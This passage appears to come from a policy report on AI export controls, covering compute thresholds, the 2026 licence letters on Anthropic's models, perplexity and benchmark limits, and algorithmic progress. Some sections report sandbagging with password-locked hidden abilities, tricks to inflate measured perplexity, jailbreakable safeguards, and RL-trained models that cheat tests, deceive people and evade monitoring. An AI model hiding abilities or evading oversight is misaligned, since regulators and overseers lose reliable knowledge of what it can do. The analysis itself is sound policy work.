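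The synthetic-data rule closed a loophole, since a student model can inherit much of its teacher's ability with very little computing. But the rule treated a weak student of a powerful teacher as if it were the teacher. It was also unworkable for a company that trained a student on answers bought from a competitor, because the company would probably not know how much computing the competitor had used to train the teacher.

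Developers can also merge models by averaging the weights of two versions that share an ancestor. For example, a base model might need 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and two copies might each receive another 1.5 × 10²⁵, one for programming and one for chemistry. Each copy has a total of 9.5 × 10²⁵ and stays off the list. Averaging them takes almost no computing and involves no training, but the merged model draws on 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in all. Because the entry did not mention merging, one engineer could count only the training behind one copy and another could count all of it, and they would disagree about whether the merged model needed a licence.

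Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempted solutions and learns from the good ones, is harder still. Suppose a developer does the following with a model of 200 billion parameters:

- trains it on 75 trillion tokens of ordinary data: 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations
- has it generate 30 trillion tokens of attempts, at 2N operations each: 1.2 × 10²⁵
- trains it on the best quarter of those attempts: 0.9 × 10²⁵

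The total is 11.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. But the developer could reasonably argue that the attempts are synthetic data and that training on them makes up only 9.1 per cent of the training operations. Generating them would then not count, which would reduce the total to 9.9 × 10²⁵. An official could also reasonably reply that generating attempts is a step in the training itself, and the note required exporters to count every step.

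The count also treated all training operations as equally valuable. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised the score of a version of V3 on a set of competition mathematics problems from about 16 to over 70 per cent. This took roughly 4 per cent as many chip-hours as training V3. A developer could therefore stop ordinary training well below 10²⁶ operations and use the rest of the allowance for the kind of training that improves the model most.

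### What the developer knows and the file does not show

Developers usually set a computing budget before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether a model will need a licence. This gives the compute threshold an advantage over any test of the finished model, because a company can choose a secure site before the weights exist. A cloud provider can also roughly estimate a customer's training compute from how many chips the customer rents and for how long. The agency therefore warned American providers to ask questions when a foreign company's US subsidiary rented enough computing to train a controlled model.

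Someone who has only the finished model file cannot calculate its training compute, because the file shows how many parameters the model has but not how much data the developer used. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens used 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, while one trained on 238 trillion tokens reaches 10²⁶, yet the two files can be exactly the same size. Training compute is therefore an objective parameter only for people who can see reliable training records.

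At first, the entry covered few models unnecessarily, because few companies could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But it applied to any "artificial intelligence model", whatever its purpose, so it would also have covered a very large video generator or driving system.

Under-inclusion was a more serious problem. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Entry 4E091 had no lower threshold for such models. A closed model for designing proteins could have been trained with a hundredth of the listed amount of computing and exported anywhere without a licence under the entry. Better training methods also make any fixed compute threshold less effective over time.

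### Models trained outside the United States

The entry also covered weights that had never been in the United States, if they were above the threshold and the developer had trained them on advanced chips subject to US export rules. Nvidia's advanced chips are subject to those rules wherever they are made.

A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on H100s would have needed an American licence to copy its own weights to its own data centre in Egypt. Under the regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), further training or quantisation (storing the weights in fewer bits) did not remove this requirement. The company would still have needed a licence if it had compressed the model on a chip that the rules did not cover.

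In guidance of May 2025, the agency treated Huawei's Ascend AI chips as subject to US export rules too, because American technology, software or equipment had probably gone into making them. A company could avoid this part of the rule only by training its model entirely on chips that those rules did not cover. The weights' legal status therefore depended on the origin of the chips used in training, which the file does not show either.

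### Publication and the moving floor

The entry did not cover weights that a developer had published. A company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could lawfully post them online, where anyone could download them, including the Chinese army. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted this because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. Among those who benefit, it mentioned safety researchers and small firms that build translation tools on open models.

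Anyone could also train a published model further, up to a limit, and the result would still be exempt. The entry set the limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the floor described below, whichever was higher, but the agency's explanation of the rule gave the limit as 2 × 10²⁵. If a company added 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations to a published model trained with 8 × 10²⁵, the result would have been exempt under the entry but controlled according to the explanation.

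The publication of model weights also affected the controls on closed models. The drafters exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model, because a foreign government has little reason to steal a model when it can download a better one for free. The exemption wrote the Wassenaar members' test of foreign availability into the entry, so that the threshold would rise automatically as better open-weight models were released.

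The wording did not quite do this, because it set the floor in operations rather than ability. Officials or exporters had to work out how many operations the best published methods would need to match the best open-weight model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Every closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. If the answer was 3 × 10²⁶, a closed model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations would be exempt even if secret methods had made it far better than the open one, while a closed model trained on poor data with 4 × 10²⁶ operations would stay on the list even if it was worse.

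To give exporters certainty, the drafters also said that the floor should not fall when training methods improved. The exemption would therefore gradually cover more capable models, even if nobody released another open model, because developers could use new methods to train better models below the same floor.

New releases could raise the floor abruptly. If officials had been enforcing the entry in July 2026, they would have had to deal with Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model. On an average of general benchmarks, it might come close enough to the strongest closed models to exempt some of them, although they are much better at the attacks that officials worry about. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, it succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models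 succeeded six or seven times. In a test with 41 software flaws, it never ran arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so for about twenty.

A Chinese company could thus have removed American models from the American list by publishing a strong open model. An American developer could have removed its own closed models in the same way.

### Encryption controls as a precedent

The United States had already spent years trying to control software that anyone could copy. Until the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition. The list still includes encryption in entry 5A002, which begins at these key lengths:

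- more than 56 bits for symmetric encryption, where both sides use the same secret key;
- more than 512 bits for public-key methods based on factoring large numbers;
- more than 112 bits for methods based on elliptic curves.

A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Key length is a much better objective parameter than training compute, because an engineer can find it in a product's specification and confirm it by examining the program.

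Key length is a very poor way to separate dangerous products from ordinary ones, however. Web browsers and phones routinely use keys of 128 bits or longer, so the limit covers almost every computer on sale. Officials responded by adding exclusions rather than raising the limit. Under the mass-market rule, products on general sale move to a less restrictive entry once the agency, or in some cases the seller, has classified them. Other notes exclude bank machines, smart cards and many household products, and one official example is an exercise bike with a built-in web browser.

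Entry 4E091 had no exclusion for mass-market products. Phone makers install small models on millions of handsets, and some of these models are distilled from much larger ones. Under the synthetic-data rule, shipping a handset abroad with such a model could arguably have counted as exporting controlled weights.

Publicly available encryption source code is also mostly free of export controls. Since 2000 exporters have been able to post it online after notifying the government, and since 2021 they have needed to notify it only for non-standard encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the old controls failed because knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software, and they see the same problem with open-weight models.

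The comparison with encryption is weaker for closed models. A good programmer abroad could write a strong encryption program from a textbook, so withholding the American version achieved little. Nobody can work out a large model's weights from a paper that describes it. A developer without the weights would have to train a model, and 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about 289 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. As long as the weights stay secret and the chips are hard to get, a control on closed weights withholds something that a buyer cannot easily make.

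### Source code, weights and free speech

The encryption controls also faced a First Amendment challenge. In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence, and he sued. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion over whether to allow publication.

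The ruling ceased to be precedent when the court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the lawsuit ended without a new appeal decision. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it accepted that the government may have legitimate reasons to regulate what the code does.

These rulings do not extend easily to weights. People write and read source code, but training produces weights automatically, as billions of numbers that nobody can read as text. Weights are closer to object code, the machine instructions a computer makes from source code, and the Bernstein panel deliberately left object code undecided. Researchers do study weights and publish them to share their results, so the free-speech argument has some force. But a court that accepted it would probably still ask, as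 in *Junger*, whether the rule was aimed at what the file does rather than at any idea it expresses.

The argument is strongest against a ban on publishing weights, which 4E091 did not contain. It is weaker when a company wants to sell a secret file to one foreign customer, because the company is not trying to tell the public anything. If Congress or a future administration extended the control to open weights, Bernstein's objection to official discretion would become much more relevant, particularly if officials refused permission by default.

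### Theft and insecure storage

The best reason to list weights is that a single theft can be permanent, because the owner cannot recall the copy, switch it off or see who is using it. Theft can also be quick. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would occupy 2.8 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over six hours. The Bureau of Industry and Security also pointed out that someone who holds the weights can more easily remove developers' safeguards, such as refusals to help with weapons.

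The entry aimed to prevent theft by regulating the owner of the weights, since a thief would not apply for a licence. Without it, an American company could copy its best model to a poorly guarded data centre abroad to give customers there faster service. Under the entry, the company could use the licence exception only if the site met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Developers have commercial reasons to protect their weights, but they do not suffer all the harm if a stolen model helps someone attack a hospital. A government therefore has good reason to require more protection than a company would choose.

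Training compute also works better for this purpose than at a border, because the owner has the training records and the models that cost the most to train are usually among the most attractive to steal. The storage rules would have interfered with relatively little trade, since foreign customers could still use the models remotely.

The export rule set no security standard for weights that stayed in the United States, where American developers keep many of their most valuable models and where a spy could steal them just as well. A law on weight security could use the same training-compute threshold and apply to every site.

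### Removal from the list

The government announced in a press release that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, eight months before the storage standards were due to apply in January 2026. The press release did not remove 4E091 from the regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren formally questioned whether the press release was a rule.

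The agency sent the White House a replacement on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). 4E091 was still in the regulations when the government decided in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's two most advanced models, but officials instead sent the company a letter naming the models. The rule of 19 November 2026 deleted 4E091, and the changes that Morrison Foerster lists include no new entry for weights.

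## Defining a model by what it can do

A threshold on training compute, like the one in 4E091, measures what a developer put into a model. A government worried about hacking or weapons design cares more about what the finished model can do. It could set a limit on a test score, or describe a function such as recommending videos. In June 2026 the US government instead named two models.

### The letter to Anthropic

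On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 made much of the same ability available to the public, with safeguards against misuse. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note based on press reports, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says US Has Lifted Fable 5 AI Model Ban* reports that Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

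The letter cited two legal grounds:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- section 744.22 of the export regulations, under which officials can tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

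The second ground fits the order badly. The letter covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and contained no explanation of which military intelligence uses the models made possible. A website operator can usually infer a user's country from the network address, but has no similar way to tell a Canadian in Chicago from an American. Anthropic could not separate foreign persons from other users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

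It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export, since the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised since 2009 that providing computing over a network does not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes the government's likely reply that a foreign developer can extract the technology by training its own model on many of the answers. Engineers can also work back from a program's object code to its source code, with difficulty, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a listed item. That might work for an answer about building a missile part, but the letter mentioned neither answers nor listed items.

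On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The letter did not cover Fable 5, so the public model remained unavailable for a few days after the more dangerous one was back in use. The exemption depended on who the users were, much as an end-use control does.

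Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted 18 days. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July.

By then a customer had sued the government. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, filed its suit on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It asked the court to strike down the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the model counted as "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects. The government withdrew the order a week later. American courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to undo, unless the same thing is likely to happen again.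 The suit does not appear to have produced a ruling, so the legal question is still open.

### A name instead of a parameter

The letter clearly named its two models but gave other developers no way to tell whether theirs would need a licence. It is also unclear whether the letter would have covered a Fable 5 that a customer had trained further, or a successor called Fable 5.1. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, at about the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because the government asked it to.

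The lack of a number had one advantage for the government. Nvidia could design chips to fall just below each published limit, but Anthropic had no such limit to design around and had to negotiate.

Mayer Brown suggests that once officials have identified the technical parameters that worry them, they could publish a control under 0Y521, a series of temporary entries for items not yet on the list that officials consider important for military, intelligence or foreign policy reasons. An entry normally lasts a year unless officials extend it. Unlike the letter, the control would apply to every developer whose model met the description.

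Officials have used the series for AI once, in January 2020, when they listed software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The entry had no performance threshold and covered only programs with four features, one of which was a graphical interface for picking out examples of the object. This kept the entry narrow, but on a literal reading a developer could avoid it by selling a version that users ran by typing commands.

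An entry for models like Mythos 5 would be harder to write because weaker models can also read code and run programs. The drafters would have to specify how well a model does these things, which would require a test.

### Perplexity

One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each position in a text, the model gives every possible token a probability. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that root, which is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens at each position. A perfect predictor would score 1.

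Developers usually report the natural logarithm, which they call log-perplexity or loss:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

In the example it is ln 4, or about 1.39. Lower is better.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use log-perplexity for shared safety standards, and he published the company's own scores. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 across these models. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the score fell by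 about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, models would pass from one limit to another set 0.05 lower in less than four months.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they endorsed perplexity as the measure but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A government could also put a perplexity limit in a control list.

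Perplexity has an advantage over training compute. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a third of the operations, the model may fall below a compute threshold, but its perplexity will be the same.

### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the discussion and published the company's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. However, a limit based on loss would leave out reinforcement learning, the second stage.

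The Chinese technology column 极客慢生活 gives the figures for four OpenAI models in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026). The index is Anthropic's internal measure of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that prohibited any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, although their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

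Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them, and Anthropic found in 2025 that models trained this way also deceived people and evaded monitoring in other situations. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that companies could also spend the time below the limit looking for better training methods.

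These objections show that loss is a poor limit on its own, but a limit on loss could still slow development. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity and finds that their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (between 35 and 75 per cent as fast). If closed models behave similarly, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. That assumption is doubtful, because companies under a limit would put far more effort into everything it did not cover.

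In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea despite these problems, but they would also limit research into better pretraining methods. Otherwise, companies would build up unused discoveries and could catch up very quickly if the perplexity limit loosened or one of them broke it.

### Same text, different scores

Perplexity is an objective parameter only if everyone measures it the same way. OpenAI tested its models on a private sample of its own code, which another company could not use. Models also divide text into tokens differently, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If the first divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.90. If the second uses 900 longer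 tokens, it scores 1.00 and looks weaker. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily provide a shared set of test texts.

Deliberate distortion is harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some correct tokens.

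A company could do the same thing more discreetly by multiplying all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and assigning the remaining tenth to a token that never occurs. This adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the log-perplexity, so a model with a true score of 0.76 would score 0.865, close to GPT-4.5's. The company could reverse the change after the test and lose nothing. An auditor who could read the code would notice this trick, but might find it much harder to judge a company that changed its training goal and said it had good technical reasons.

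### Benchmarks and hazard tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, so a regulator could in principle list every model that scores above a certain percentage. But scores bunch together near the top. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2 per cent in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93 per cent. A threshold of 85 per cent would have put GPT-4 in the same category as every better model.

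Combining many benchmarks makes models easier to compare. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method behind the capability scores, which is to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model on one scale. If two models both get 97 per cent on an easy test, but one gets 10 per cent on a hard test and the other gets 40, the model with 40 receives a higher score. Developers don't have to run every test. This is convenient for research, but under a regulation, two laboratories that chose different tests could put the same model on opposite sides of a limit.

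A high general score also doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Hazard tests measure the harmful ability directly. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one kind of test for biological weapons, in which two groups of novices carry out a simulated sequence of steps, one group with a model's help and the other without. The result is the difference between the groups' success rates.

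Defining a model by what it can do is much closer to what a government wants to control, but the measurement is expensive and noisy. Suppose 10 out of 30 novices succeed at a task with the model and 6 out of 30 succeed without it. The model seems to add 13 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −9 to +35, so the test could not show whether the model was above or below a 10-point limit.

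Computer attacks are easier to repeat. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, used a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5, so a limit at step 24 would fall within a wide gap. A limit based on completed attacks would be less reliable with only ten attempts, because Kimi K3's one success is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

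The evaluators ran the closed models without their usual safeguards, and any list entry would have to specify whether testers should do the same. With its safeguards working, Fable 5 might have passed a test that it would fail without them. Missile controls offer a sensible precedent, since they define a drone's range by its design and disregard operating restrictions. An equivalent rule for AI would require testing a model with its safeguards removed. It would also treat well-protected and unprotected services as the same item, so the drafters would have to reward good safeguards through licence conditions.

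A hazard test also creates a disclosure problem like the one that kept the Novichoks off the chemical schedules. Developers cannot tell in advance whether their models are on the list unless officials publish the exact tasks, but then developers can train for them and attackers may learn something useful.

### When a low score is worth having

Developers normally want high scores because they attract customers. A licence requirement for high-scoring models gives them a reason to want low scores, which are easy to produce. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for models with a basic setup and for the same models with better tools, prompts and supporting software, because these improvements raise scores. A company could test its model with the basic setup, report the score truthfully and still stay under the limit.

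A developer could also train a model to hide an ability. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that developers can lower a model's scores on questions about dangerous subjects without lowering its general scores, and that a password can restore the hidden ability. A regulator who compared the two sets of scores might not notice anything unusual.

Passing a test is therefore firmer evidence than failing one. A model that breaks into the simulated network has the ability, but one that fails may have held back, or the tester may have used poor tools. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* raises a related problem. Under their safety policies, the large developers justify releasing a model partly by citing upper limits on its risk, and tests that the best models now pass can no longer supply such limits.

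For this reason, measured capability is a better basis for adding a model to a control list than for clearing it. Officials could presume that any very large model is covered until its developer gives an independent laboratory full access, including to the version without safeguards. Foundries already work under a similar presumption when they export advanced chips. Applying one to models would be slow and would depend on testers who can elicit as much capability from a model as its developer can.

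### China's list of functions

China lists AI technologies by what they do. Its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export bans companies from exporting some technologies and requires a licence for others. In August 2020 the commerce and science ministries added several AI technologies to the group that needs a licence, including speech synthesis, voice-controlled interfaces, automatic marking of exams and personalised content recommendation based on data analysis. None of these entries specifies a speed, size or minimum score.

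The revision was the first since 2008 and came two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. It gave the Chinese government a say in any sale that included the app's recommendation algorithm. ByteDance said it would comply. When the two governments reached an outline agreement on TikTok in September 2025, Chinese officials said they would review the export of the technology involved.

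A definition based on function still applies when a system's performance changes. A recommendation system that becomes ten times better is still covered, and ByteDance could not have avoided the entry by making its algorithm 5 per cent weaker. But the entry's wording covers a bookshop's "customers also bought" feature as well as TikTok's algorithm. It is also unclear whether the entry covers general-purpose models. These can recommend products too, so a Chinese company that sells a chatbot abroad could arguably be exporting recommendation technology.

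Officials settle such questions case by case. A company needs approval in principle before it starts serious negotiations with a foreign buyer, and a licence once it has signed the contract. This gives the government wide discretion, which was probably part of the attraction in 2020. The American rule of November 2026 exempts commercial recommender systems, which China restricts, on the grounds that they pose no great threat to national security. The rules differ because the United States was trying to keep computing power from the Chinese military, while China was protecting a valuable commercial technology.

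## How quickly thresholds go out of date

Unlike China's functional entries, a numerical threshold needs revising because it can go out of date in three ways. Ordinary products can come to exceed it, developers can learn to reach the same capability with less computing, and capability can start to come from something the list does not measure.

### Ordinary products above the limit

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, finds from chip specifications that peak 16-bit performance has grown by 36 per cent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. On its figures, Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti gaming card of 2018 has a TPP of about 1,760 and the RTX 3090 Ti of early 2022 about 2,560. The RTX 4090 passed 4,800 in the month the US government first adopted that number as a threshold. Gaming cards have improved more slowly since. The RTX 5090 of January 2025 has a TPP about 27 per cent higher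 than the RTX 4090's, an increase of 11 per cent a year.

Limits on quantity also go out of date, because the same money buys more computing power each year. Epoch AI calculated that, after inflation, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more TPP each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, if chips with a combined 12 million TPP, the limit in the November 2026 rule, cost $20 million today, the same amount of TPP would cost about $2.7 million in five years. It now takes 334 B200s to exceed the limit. If chips improve by 36 per cent a year, it would take about 72 of the chips available in five years, as many as Nvidia already fits in one rack.

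A fixed national allotment becomes a smaller share of world sales as the market grows. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. After two years at that rate, the allotment's share is about a sixth of what it was.

For limits on training compute, the relevant count is the number of models that reach them. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 published models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that might have been. Where developers disclosed too little for a direct calculation, its researchers often inferred the compute from benchmark scores. Their estimates for models with known compute were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so they could not reliably tell whether a model near the limit was above or below it.

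Two forecasts from 2025 agree that the numbers will rise quickly:

- *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects the world's stock of AI computing and divides the training share among models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. It expects 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.
- Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from expected spending on the largest training run. Its median forecast is about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with alternative scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030.

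Both probably undercount models, because they rely on a database of notable ones. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later variants as one model, whereas an entry like 4E091 covered every version a company might export.

### Less computing for the same capability

Researchers call the fall in the compute needed for a given capability "algorithmic progress", although better training data probably explains much of it. Policy papers most often quote a fall by a factor of 3 each year. This figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others, who looked at 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of estimates, from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year.

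The top of that range comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. For each of a dozen capability levels, the analysis finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and then estimates how the compute required has changed. Epoch AI's review *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) collects these and other estimates.

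| Estimate | Method | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | Statistical model, pretraining only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Statistical model | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | Compute of similar models over time | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, median | Lines through the most efficient models | 16 | – |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same lines, with subjective weights | 57 | – |
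| Epoch AI, best guess | Judgement, all training included | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The estimates differ partly because researchers ask different questions. MIRI measured catch-up, or how quickly cheaper models match what an expensive one has already done. Others study how much the strongest models gain from better methods. Catch-up is the relevant measure for a fixed threshold, and it may well be the faster of the two, because later developers can train on a leading model's output.

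The data are also limited because many developers do not disclose their training compute, so a trend line may be based on only a few models. MIRI's slopes range from about 2 times a year, based on two models released five weeks apart, to almost 30,000 times a year. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that this spread made the method unreliable and that newer models are more likely to have been trained with the tests in mind. The critic agreed that 3 times a year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

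The statistical models avoid some of this noise, but some of them assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that one developer can need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. Most estimates also account poorly for reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

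Algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The study attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and to a better balance between model size and data, two changes that help large runs most. The study extrapolates from very small experiments, but if its findings are right, the headline figures are too high for small runs.

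Prices for a fixed capability have fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) warns that these figures also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and extra training that makes models cheaper to run. They are therefore a poor guide to how fast a training threshold has to fall. A drafter could reasonably plan for the threshold to fall by a factor of 10 a year and check that the rule would still make sense at a factor of 3.

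### How fast a threshold has to fall

Suppose a capability takes T₀ FLOP to train today, and the compute required falls by a factor of g each year. To keep covering models with that capability, the threshold after t years has to be:

T = T₀ ÷ gᵗ

The table applies this to a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It also shows how many H100s could complete the run in 90 days, working with 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of peak speed.

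| Years from now | Threshold at 3 times a year | H100s | Threshold at 10 times a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 10²⁶ | 32,500 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,800 | 10²⁵ | 3,250 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 10²⁴ | 325 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 10²³ | 32 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 134 | 10²¹ | Less than 1 |

In the bottom right-hand case, one RTX 4090 could do the arithmetic in about three months, though its memory might be too small. In a very similar example, Barnett says that control through computing would probably become infeasible once somebody could train a dangerous model on a single consumer card.

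The five-year figures are much less reliable than the one-year figures. If efficiency gains are smaller for small runs, the threshold would not have to fall as far. Many models trained with little compute also get their ability from models trained with much more. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute, but it could not have been trained without the teacher. If a rule prevented the large runs, small runs would probably catch up more slowly.

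Algorithmic progress could also speed up. Scher and Thiergart point out that it comes from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate fairly early. There are already some signs of this. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

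### Capability from uncounted inputs

A model can also improve without more training if developers let it reason for longer before it answers, or have it make many attempts and pick the best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a way of adding capability after training. A threshold on training compute does not count the compute used this way.

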